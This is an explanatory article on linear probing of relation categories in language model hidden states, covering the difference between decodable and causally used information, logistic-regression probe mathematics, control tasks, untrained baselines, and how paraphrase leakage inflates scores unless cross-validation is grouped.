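# Linear probing of relation representations in language models and evidence of causal use

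## What does it mean to say that a language model represents a relation?

Linear probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds at some point inside it. A researcher runs the network on many labelled examples, records the numbers it computes partway through, and trains a simple classifier (the linear probe) to predict the labels from those numbers alone, without changing the network. Researchers have used probes on language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, to look for parts of speech, sentence structure and factual knowledge. They have also looked for relations, such as whether a line of algebra states the perimeter or the area of a rectangle, whether two words are opposites, or whether one object is to the left of another.

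When these probes succeed, as they often do, people tend to write that the model "represents" the relation. This can mean anything from "a classifier could detect the relation in the model's activations" to "the model uses this information to produce its answer". Most disputes about probing concern claims that fall between these two meanings.

### One word problem, layer by layer

A farmer has 40 metres of fence and wants to enclose the largest possible rectangular field. A written solution needs two equations. The perimeter equation, 2 × (length + width) = 40, limits the sides, and the area equation, area = length × width, gives the quantity to maximise. *Concept Probing in Large LLMs*, a self-published project page, describes probing experiments on many paraphrases of this kind of problem.

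A language model receives the text as a string of tokens: words, fragments of words, digits, symbols such as "+" and "=". It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between token positions, in the models at issue here only from earlier tokens to later ones. A small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

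$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter the layer and $h_{\ell}$ for the vectors that leave it. (The equations omit a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) The plus signs matter most here. A layer adds its output to what was already there, so the vector after layer $\ell$ equals the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have contributed up to that point. This running sum at a token position is the residual stream, a way of describing these models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The hidden state is the value of that sum at one moment: the vector for one token after one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, produces 32 hidden states for every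 token. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

The "=" in the perimeter equation and the "=" in the area equation start as the same vector, apart from a position embedding that some models add. Attention then adds information from the tokens before each one, such as "perimeter" or "area", and the two hidden states become different. At some layer, the vector at "=" may differ systematically between the two types of equation. A probe for equation type tests for that difference.

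### Three things that go by the same name

The literature uses "relation representation" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A relation category is a label for the relation that a text expresses. In the fence problem, the categories are the perimeter equation and the area equation, and *Concept Probing in Large LLMs* adds a third, a bound on a quantity. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, use relations between words: synonyms (happy, joyful), antonyms (happy, sad), hypernyms, where the second word is more general (dog, animal), and hyponyms, where it is more specific (dog, beagle). They put each pair into neutral templates such as "Consider A and B together". None of the templates names the relation, so a probe has to detect it from how the model represents the two words. A category need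 not be tied to a particular token, and Diera and Scherp average the model's representations over all the tokens in the sentence before training the probe.

A relation's category carries less information than a full statement. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" both belong to the category "left of", so a probe that only recognises this category can't tell which object is where. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes concepts from propositions. An ordinary probe can detect the concept *cat*, but detecting the proposition *the cat sat on the mat* requires a more elaborate probe.

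An operator is the symbol or word that indicates which operation or equation applies, such as "plus", "times" or "=". Unlike a category, it is a token with a definite position in the text, so its hidden state is a natural place to probe. However, the perimeter equation contains a "+" and the area equation does not, so a probe trained on the hidden states at "+" and "×" can sort perimeter from area just by telling the two symbols apart, which is possible even before the first layer runs. A probe at "=" cannot do this, because the symbol is the same in both equations.

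Representing a relation can also mean computing a function from the subject's vector to the object's vector. For "capital of", this function maps France to Paris. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "plays", which maps Miles Davis to trumpet, and tests whether a single linear map can do this for all subjects of a relation. A model could clearly distinguish questions about capitals from questions about languages, and so pass any test for the category, without containing one matrix that maps every country to its capital.

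### Thermometers

The earliest probing studies date from 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Xing Shi and colleagues did the same with the hidden states of a translation system. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the layer-by-layer linear version, using image classifiers, not language models. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Each probe has its own trainable parameters and does not affect what it measures. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block of layers, and it rarely rose along the way.

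A linear probe can do better on a later layer even though each layer works only from the previous layer's output and so cannot add information about the input. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as raw file bytes. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person would recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a linear probe's accuracy depends on the form the information takes, in particular on whether a weighted sum of the layer's numbers is enough to separate the classes.

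For the same reason, saying that a language model contains some piece of information is a very weak claim. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. So if the text of the fence problem determines which equation a line states, the hidden states determine it too, and we don't need an experiment to establish that. A probe can show that the information is in a simple, accessible form at a given layer.

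Philosophers who have looked at the question require more for representation than accessible information, though some work on probing has assumed that accessible information is enough. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) spells out the strong form of this assumption, on which a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. People use the information about the streets to find their way, but nothing they do depends on the information about the ink, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the hidden states bear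 information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the hidden states can in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion is what would let a representation explain a mistake. If a model writes the perimeter formula where the area formula belongs, "it took this for a perimeter step" is an explanation only if some internal state misrepresented the step.

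### Decodable, selective, used

For experimental purposes it helps to split "the model represents the relation" into three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the relation category is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from hidden states not used in training the probe, with a score above a stated baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates the need for a baseline with a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. Diera and Scherp have five equally common classes (four relations plus unrelated pairs), so guessing gets 20%. A stricter baseline is a probe on the same network with random weights. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A probe on a trained model therefore has to score higher than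 one on an untrained copy before the result can be credited to training. A low score is only weak evidence that the relation is absent, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the probe may have been too simple to find it.

A probe can also do well because, with enough examples, it has memorised which labels go with certain words. The stronger claim is therefore that a probe is more accurate on the category than on a matched control. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the standard control in 2019. Researchers give each word type a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's accuracy.

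$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Random labels have no pattern, so a probe can only succeed on them by memorising. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the 95% is very weak evidence that the model represents the relation. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. They found that it tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones, which is a major reason to keep probes linear.

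Belinkov cautions that this control suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. This caution applies to equation type, which is a property of a whole line of text. Studies of relations mostly guard against memorisation by how they split their data. Diera and Scherp allow no word to appear in both the training and the test pairs, and *Concept Probing in Large LLMs* keeps all solutions to one paraphrase of a problem on the same side of the split. These precautions are sensible, but they block only the shortcuts that the researchers anticipated.

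The strongest claim is causal use, meaning that the model's output depends on the represented relation. Establishing this requires intervention, because even a high probe score doesn't measure what the later layers do with the hidden state. A researcher changes the relation information in the hidden state, leaves as much of the rest as possible alone, and checks what the model then writes. Supplying the perimeter category should make the model more likely to write a perimeter equation. Removing the category should make the model worse at whatever depends on it, which is the idea behind amnesic probing.

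To show that a language model uses a representation, an experiment has to measure how changing that representation affects the model's own output. Diera and Scherp switch selected components of the hidden state on and off, but they measure the effect on their probe. They rightly state that they make no causal claim about the words the model predicts. Their experiment identifies which components the probe uses, but doesn't establish whether the model uses them too.

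Belinkov's survey, the usual reference for this gap, attributes it to how probing experiments are set up. Researchers train a model for one task, freeze it, collect its hidden states and train a second system, the probe, for a different task. The probe's score does not involve the model's original task. One study in the survey, by Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy, shows that such scores can be misleading. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task, but probes could still recover the property.

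The intervention studies that Belinkov reviews had mixed results. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model got better at examples designed to test verb agreement. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes could read very well and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. So models use only some of the information that probes find, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which. Five years after Belinkov, Barez and colleagues still list "the model uses P" among the inappropriate conclusions from probing. They recommend using probes to establish that information is present, compare layers, and suggest hypotheses that an intervention can then test.

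A model may represent the distinction between perimeter and area in several places and use only one of them to solve the fence problem. A probe that finds the distinction may therefore have found a representation the model doesn't use. This is especially easy to overlook with relations, because it is hard to see how anything could solve the problem without distinguishing perimeter from area.

### Why the experiments use small models

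Nearly all of the work on relation categories uses models that are small by current standards, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Diera and Scherp use Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B. *Concept Probing in Large LLMs* uses Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, which have roughly 3 billion parameters each. A follow-up page, *Representation Engineering of LLM Reasoning*, uses models with up to 14 billion.

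Researchers use these models mainly because their weights are public, which lets them read any hidden state and also overwrite it, an important step in testing causal use. A commercial model that returns only text allows neither. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia with interpretability research in mind, and GPT-2 is old enough to serve as a common reference point.

Storage is the other reason. *Concept Probing in Large LLMs* saved the residual stream at every layer for about 632 pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, which took up about 100 GB when compressed. For Phi-2 on the fence problem, that is about 170 MB per pair. A single researcher can manage this at 3 billion parameters, but larger models generally have more layers and longer vectors, which make the files larger.

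## How does a logistic-regression probe read a relation from a layer?

A logistic-regression probe computes a score for each relation category from a hidden state and picks the category with the highest score. Researchers usually fit a separate probe for each layer, using the same training and test examples, so any difference between two layers' results comes from the hidden states.

### From a text to a prediction

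A researcher needs one vector per layer to represent each text. For an equation, this can be the hidden state at "=". In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes to tell mathematical problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. These probes used the last token of the prompt, the only position that can attend to the whole text. Averaging over all tokens, as Diera and Scherp do, avoids guessing where the relation is encoded, but it can weaken the signal. If only one token in ten differs between two categories, the averages differ by a tenth as much as the vectors at that token.

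The researcher then runs the model once on each text and saves the chosen vector after every layer. With 400 prompts, 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector, Nabi saves about 11.5 million numbers. Diera and Scherp also save the separate outputs of attention and the MLP, so they can fit three probes per layer.

Some dimensions of a hidden state vary over a much wider range than others. To put them on one scale, the researcher subtracts each dimension's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

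$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ should come from the training examples alone. Computing them on the whole dataset would let the test examples influence the probe.

With $K$ categories, the probe gives category $k$ the probability

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot \tilde{h} + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot \tilde{h} + b_j)}$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights, one for each dimension of the hidden state, and $b_k$ is a single number, the bias, which raises or lowers the category's score for every example. The exponential makes each score positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. This conversion from scores to probabilities is the softmax. Fitting the probe means finding the weights and biases that minimise

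$$J = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ is the correct category of example $i$. The left-hand term shrinks as the probe puts more probability on the correct categories. The right-hand term is the L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies them by a strength $\alpha$. Without a penalty, a probe that already separates the training examples perfectly could always lower its loss by doubling its weights, and the fitting would never settle.

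The penalty strength is often set in software through $C = 1/(\alpha n)$, so a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. scikit-learn's `LogisticRegression` applies a penalty by default. One of its fitting methods, liblinear, handles only two classes at a time, so with several relations it needs a separate yes-or-no classifier for each one instead of the joint formula above.

The penalty strength $\alpha$ can change the result, and choosing it by the test score would bias that score. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) avoided this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict which copied states would produce the right answer. They divided the questions into five folds and scored each fold with a probe trained on the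 other four. To choose $\alpha$ for each probe, they compared eight values by cross-validation within its four training folds. They kept all hidden states from one question in the same fold so that near-copies of the test data wouldn't appear in training.

### A worked example with two dimensions

Suppose the hidden state at some "=" has only two dimensions, with values 3.0 and 0.14. In the training data the dimensions have means of 2.0 and 0.10 and standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.04, so the standardised vector is (0.5, 1.0). A fitted probe for the three equation categories might then give these results:

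| Category | Weights | Bias | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| Area | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.61 |
| Bound | (−1, −2) | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The area score, for instance, is −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.0 = 1.5. It is the highest of the three, so the probe classifies the line as an area equation. The example adds −log 0.61, or about 0.49, to the sum in the loss if that is correct, and 0.99 if the line is a perimeter equation.

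The probe scores perimeter and area equally wherever the second standardised dimension is 1.5 times the first. These points form a straight line through the plane, and the probe predicts area on one side and perimeter on the other. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the boundary between two categories is a flat surface with 4,095 dimensions.

The example also shows why standardising matters. A weight of 2 on the second dimension corresponds to 2 / 0.04 = 50 in the model's original units, whereas a weight of 2 on the first corresponds to 1. If the probe worked on the raw numbers, the penalty on the second weight would be 2,500 times as large, and the probe would tend to neglect that dimension merely because its values are small. (The same division converts a probe's direction back into the model's own units, which researchers need when they want to alter a hidden state.)

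### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It can be misleading when some categories are rare. Take 100 test equations, of which 80 are perimeter equations, 15 are area equations and 5 are bounds:

| True category | Predicted perimeter | Predicted area | Predicted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Area | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Bound | 4 | 1 | 0 |

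The probe gets 78 + 9 = 87 right, an accuracy of 87%. It also never recognises a bound.

The F1 score of a category combines precision (for area, the fraction of lines labeled "area" that are area equations) with recall (the fraction of area equations that are labeled "area"). It equals twice the number of correct predictions of the category, divided by the sum of the category's predictions and true cases. For perimeter this is 2 × 78 / (88 + 80) = 0.93, for area 2 × 9 / (12 + 15) = 0.67, and for bound 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.53. A probe that always predicted "perimeter" would reach 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.30.

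Diera and Scherp have equal numbers of pairs for each relation, so plain accuracy works well. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains probes in Pythia-160M to separate each word category from the rest of the vocabulary. Because each category is rare by comparison, the paper gives it more weight during training and reports balanced accuracy, the average recall over classes. On average, only 17% of the states that Mehrafarin and Konstas copied in Llama 3.1 8B led to the right answer, so their classes were also imbalanced. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance AUROC is 0.5, however rare the positives are.

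### Why training accuracy means nothing here

All of these scores have to come from held-out data, because a linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can classify every training example correctly, whatever the labels are.

Three points in a plane show how this works. Unless they lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, so it can reproduce every possible labelling. With four points this fails: if opposite corners of a square share a label, no straight line separates the two labels. In general, $n$ points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) can be separated under any labelling if the space has at least $n-1$ dimensions. To see why, append a 1 to each of the $n$ vectors. The extended vectors are then linearly independent, so the equations

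$$w \cdot h_i + b = t_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

have a solution for any targets $t_i$ whatsoever. Setting the target to +1 for perimeter equations and −1 for everything else gives a perfect perimeter detector, and repeating this for each category gives a perfect probe. Nothing in the argument requires the labels to have anything to do with the text.

The problem doesn't vanish as soon as the examples outnumber the dimensions. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that with $2(d+1)$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, half of all two-way labellings are still separable. For Llama 3.1 8B that is 8,194 points, more than many probing studies have:

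| Study | Model | Dimensions | Separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 400 prompts |
| *Concept Probing in Large LLMs* | Phi-2 | 2,560 | about 1,264 solutions |
| Diera and Scherp | Pythia-70M | 512 | 4,000 training word pairs |
| Diera and Scherp | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 4,000 training word pairs |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 146 to 2,290 questions per task |

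A dataset often has many more vectors than separate items, which can make overfitting seem less likely than it is. Diera and Scherp train on 12,000 sentences, but these are 4,000 word pairs, each placed in three templates. A strong L2 penalty can stop a probe from fitting its training data perfectly, but the probe's training accuracy then depends heavily on the penalty, so that accuracy still doesn't measure what the layer contains.

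### What each control rules out

A high held-out score can still have an uninteresting explanation, and different controls address different ones.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. Nabi's probe scored 99.75% on the real labels and 48.75% on random ones, about what guessing would give with two equal classes. This is good evidence that the pipeline itself wasn't producing the high scores, for example by leaking test labels into training. The control is also useful when a paper reports only its best layer. With 400 examples, each layer's accuracy on random labels would vary by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, so the best of 28 layers would probably score above 50%. Repeating the search for the best layer on shuffled labels shows how much choosing that layer inflates the accuracy. However, shuffling example by example can't expose paraphrase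 leakage, because two paraphrases of the same problem no longer share a label.

Control tasks test how well a probe can memorise by giving each word type a random label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did barely better on the real tags (97.3%) but much better on the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

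On this control task, a probe can beat chance only on words from its training data. When the training and test data share no words, as in Diera and Scherp's experiment, even a probe that perfectly memorises its training data scores at chance on the random labels. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance, so it adds no information beyond accuracy.

The idea also applies to other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas worried that their probe might be detecting how far into the reasoning a hidden state came from, because early states produced the right answer more often. In one control they gave all states at the same position the same random label, and in another they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.62 and 0.55 for these controls, so position explains only a little of the result. In the fence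 problem, solutions tend to state the perimeter equation before the area equation, so the matching control would give every line at the same step of a solution the same random label.

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but it is only evidence that the probe isn't memorising a label for each word. Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that they look nothing like language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison and contradicted the paper's other results.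 The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since hidden states already carry the identity of the word, which is what a control task requires. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer code, so the measure reflects the effort needed to extract the labels as well as the probe's accuracy.

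A bag-of-words classifier uses only which words the text contains, not their order or anything from the model, so its accuracy shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the label. In Nabi's data, it reached 96%. Nabi had already matched prompt lengths to remove another shortcut, which lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on length alone from about 96.5% to 64.75%. The probe's 99.75% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, but less than four points above the bag-of-words classifier. Nabi rightly calls this a central limitation.

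A probe on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, shows what information was available before the model computed anything. At the shared "=" token, it should score at chance. On the embeddings of a pair of words, it may do much better, even for unseen words, because similar words have similar embeddings. The probe could learn that words like "animal" and "vehicle" tend to be the general member of a pair, and label a pair as a hypernym without comparing its two words.

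### Probing a network before training

Probing an untrained network controls for what the architecture does without learning. Attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so the hidden state at "=" contains information about the "+" before it. Higher probe accuracy at a later layer than at the embedding layer therefore doesn't show that the model learned to represent the equation type.

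*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes scored at or near the maximum on a network with random weights. The study used transformers that fill in missing cells in databases with several linked tables. The probes predicted properties such as which table a cell belongs to, which table its row links to, and how many links the row has. Training four copies of one model on different synthetic data improved the scores by less than 0.014, and lowered them in two of the four copies.

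Dubey and colleagues give two reasons. The links were part of the input, and information from the input can remain readable in the residual stream even if the network does nothing with it. In their other experiments, scrambling the links raised one model's prediction error by 83.6%, but that of the other three by only 3.4% to 6.1%, about as much as in the random network (4.9%). Only the first model relied heavily on the links, and the probe results did not distinguish it from the others. They suggest that a better target would be a property of the values in the linked rows, which a model could represent at a cell only by fetching those values from another table.

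Comparing a trained layer with an untrained baseline on accuracy alone can also understate what the trained layer encodes. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was much higher on the trained layer, at 31.4 against 20.6. The untrained network made it easy for the probe to identify each word and look up its usual tag. On the trained layer, the probe reached nearly the same accuracy while relying less on word identity.

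### Why not use a more powerful probe?

A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between the model's hidden state and the scores, which let it draw curved boundaries and combine features. Suppose the hidden state records separately whether each word in a pair is positive. Happy and joyful are both positive, while happy and sad differ. Telling synonyms from antonyms then requires checking whether the two features agree, which is the same problem as the square with matching opposite corners. A nonlinear probe can solve this problem where a linear probe fails, but only because it compares the features itself, so a researcher could easily credit the model with a relation that the probe computed.

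*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 study that used a probe with one hidden layer to detect hypernyms in BERT, an earlier language model. The study warned of inflated scores and concluded that BERT's representations did not consistently reflect the hypernym relation.

Complex probes can read information that is encoded nonlinearly. When Hewitt and Liang probed for which word each word depends on grammatically, a one-hidden-layer probe reached 92.3%, against 89.0% for a simpler bilinear one, but it also scored 93.0% on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* favours the most powerful probe available, which makes sense for estimating how much information the hidden states contain. A linear probe is better for testing what the model has already computed. Attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the hidden state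 by a weight matrix, so the next layer could pick up any category that a linear probe can read in a single step.

A linear probe also gives a direction in the hidden state for each category, but this direction is easy to misread. If one dimension contains the category plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. It therefore gives the second dimension a large weight even though that dimension contains no information about the category. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 between a probe's weights and the direction in which the hidden states vary with the probe's output (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones). The direction of variation was almost identical to the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, and they used those averages rather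 than the probe's weights to alter the model's hidden states.

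## How do paraphrases inflate a probe's score, and what does grouped cross-validation fix?

A few hundred paraphrases of the fence problem can yield thousands of hidden states, because each solution contains several equations and a researcher may sample several solutions per paraphrase. Hidden states from the same paraphrase are often similar. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe trains on near-copies of its test examples, which inflates its score. The usual remedy for this paraphrase leakage is to keep all hidden states from the same paraphrase on one side of the split, though this doesn't prevent several other kinds of leakage.

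### Cross-validation with and without groups

In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the examples into k parts of about equal size, called folds. They train a probe on all but one fold, score it on the remaining fold, and repeat this until each fold has been the test data once. The final score is the average of the k results. Five or ten folds are typical.

This procedure assumes that the examples are independent of each other. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide gives medical data as a case where they aren't: with several samples per patient, a classifier can learn to recognise the patients, and its score then says little about new ones. GroupKFold, a variant in the same software library, keeps all the samples from one patient in the same fold. For a probe on equations it works as follows:

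1. The researcher gives every hidden state a group number, for instance the number of the paraphrase it came from.
2. GroupKFold distributes whole groups over the folds, keeping the folds about equally large.
3. For each fold in turn, the researcher computes the means and standard deviations on the other folds, fits the probe there, and scores it on the fold left out.
4. Once every group has been in the test data exactly once, the researcher averages the scores.

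There must be at least as many groups as folds. If one category is rare, as bounds are in the fence problem, a fold may contain almost none of it. StratifiedGroupKFold also balances the categories across folds, as far as the groups allow.

The software can't infer the groups, and scikit-learn's most common splitting function, `train_test_split`, ignores them. Its plain `KFold` doesn't shuffle the data by default. If a file lists the hidden states of related paraphrases next to each other, most of them happen to stay in the same fold, and a researcher who later turns shuffling on may see the score jump even though the probe hasn't improved.

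### Forty paraphrases with meaningless labels

Suppose each of 40 paraphrases yields five nearly identical hidden states, 200 in total. A coin flip decides whether each paraphrase is labeled "perimeter" or "area", and all five of its hidden states get that label. Because the labels are random, a sound test should give about 50% accuracy.

Now assign each hidden state to one of five folds at random, independently of the others. When a hidden state comes up for testing, each of its four siblings (the other hidden states from the same paraphrase) has a probability of 0.2 of being in the same fold. The probe has no sibling to learn from only if all four are there. The probability of at least one sibling in the training data is therefore

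$$1 - 0.2^4 = 0.9984$$

or 99.84%, and the average test vector has 3.2 siblings in training.

Phi-2's hidden states have far more dimensions than there are paraphrases, so a linear probe can separate the paraphrases it was trained on even when coin flips decide their labels. If paraphrases from the same group have similar enough hidden states, the ones in the test data fall on the same side of the boundary as those in the training data, and the probe scores close to 100% on meaningless labels. With grouped folds, the training data contain no information about the held-out paraphrases' coin flips, so the expected accuracy returns to 50%.

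*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a very similar problem. As a control, the study trained probes on activations from two models fine-tuned on random splits of unrelated data. There should have been nothing to find, but the AUROC was close to 1.0 because ordinary cross-validation had placed duplicate and near-duplicate activation vectors on both sides of the split. Grouping the duplicates removed the leak. The study compared all vectors bit for bit, which is an easy check but catches only exact copies.

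The size of the inflation varies a lot. *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026) trained classifiers to decide how a newspaper text relates a person to a place. It first split the data by person-place pair, so pairs from the same document could end up in both the training and test sets. Keeping each document's pairs in one set lowered the scores by between 15 percentage points, for logistic regression, and 37, for an ensemble of decision trees. Although these classifiers used features of the text, not hidden states, the comparison suggests that a simple linear classifier memorises less than a tree ensemble but still enough to inflate its score considerably.

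*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found almost no inflation. Its probes detected errors in written-out reasoning, and many of the texts were variants of the same base problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. The probes were nearly perfect with or without this grouping, so memorising could hardly have improved their scores.

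### Recognising the item, recognising the wording

In the coin-flip example, all hidden states from a paraphrase share a label, so the probe only has to recognise the paraphrase. That isn't enough to predict equation type, because a solution to the fence problem contains both a perimeter equation and an area equation.

Wording can still cause leakage. Suppose a model tends to write "2l + 2w = 40" when it answers one paraphrase and "x + y = 20" when it answers another. A probe can learn each formula from one solution and then be tested on another solution that contains it. The probe may then have memorized each formula's category without learning anything that perimeter equations have in common. *Concept Probing in Large LLMs* groups its folds by paraphrase to prevent this problem, which it calls "idiom leakage".

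The two leaks need different controls. If every paraphrase has one label, a researcher can give each paraphrase a random label and rerun the pipeline. A score well above chance then reveals the leak. If paraphrases have several labels each, this control misses leakage through wording. A better control gives a random label to each combination of paraphrase and category, so that all perimeter equations from paraphrase 12 share one label and all area equations from paraphrase 12 share a label drawn independently. A probe that memorises formulas will score above chance on these labels if the split leaks, and at chance otherwise.

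### Scores below chance

Leakage can also push a score down. Many studies use matched pairs, two nearly identical texts with opposite labels. The hidden states of such a pair look roughly like

$$h_A = c + s, \qquad h_B = c - s$$

where $c$ is what the two texts share and $s$ is the usually much smaller part that depends on the label. If $h_A$ is in the training data, the probe may learn that hidden states near $c$ belong to category A. When it is tested on $h_B$, which is also near $c$, it answers A and is wrong.

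*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) measured this effect with a probe for conflicts between a supplied passage and what the model has memorised. Its dataset contains every example twice, once with a conflict and once without. Splitting the rows at random gave the probe an accuracy of 24.4% at layer 8, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Splitting by example raised it to 56%.

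*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes two probes whose scores were distorted by the same mistake of splitting related examples between training and test data. The data were pairs of replies, one of which people had preferred. A probe that judged single replies scored only 21.75%, because 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data with the opposite label. A second probe used the difference $\Delta$ between the two replies' hidden states, and also $-\Delta$, which represents the same pair in reverse order. It was designed to give $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ opposite scores, so fitting one in training guaranteed the right answer on the other. This probe scored 84.5%. When each pair was kept entirely in either the training or the test data, its accuracy was between 56.5% and 61.5%, depending on which activations it read and how the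 texts had been truncated. The paper recommends checking that the number of pairs appearing on both sides of a split is zero.

A score far below chance is therefore a reason to inspect the split rather than proof that the model lacks the information. *Coherence vs Relevance Geometry*, a forum post, describes a probe on Pythia-160M that had to tell whether a description matched the problem it came with. The AUROC was between 0.07 and 0.23 at every layer, and the post concludes that the model has no linear feature for relevance. But a missing feature should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The 126 samples consist of 21 pairs of patterns in six variants each, so near-copies with opposite labels may well have ended up in different folds. The post reports five-fold cross-validation but doesn't specify whether it kept the variants together, so leakage is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

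### Which examples belong together?

The choice of group determines what a held-out score is evidence for:

| Examples kept on one side | The score tests the probe on | Both sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of one solution | New solutions to familiar prompts | The prompt and its wording |
| All solutions to one paraphrase | New paraphrases | Phrases, variable names, numbers |
| All texts from one template | A new template | Words, numbers |
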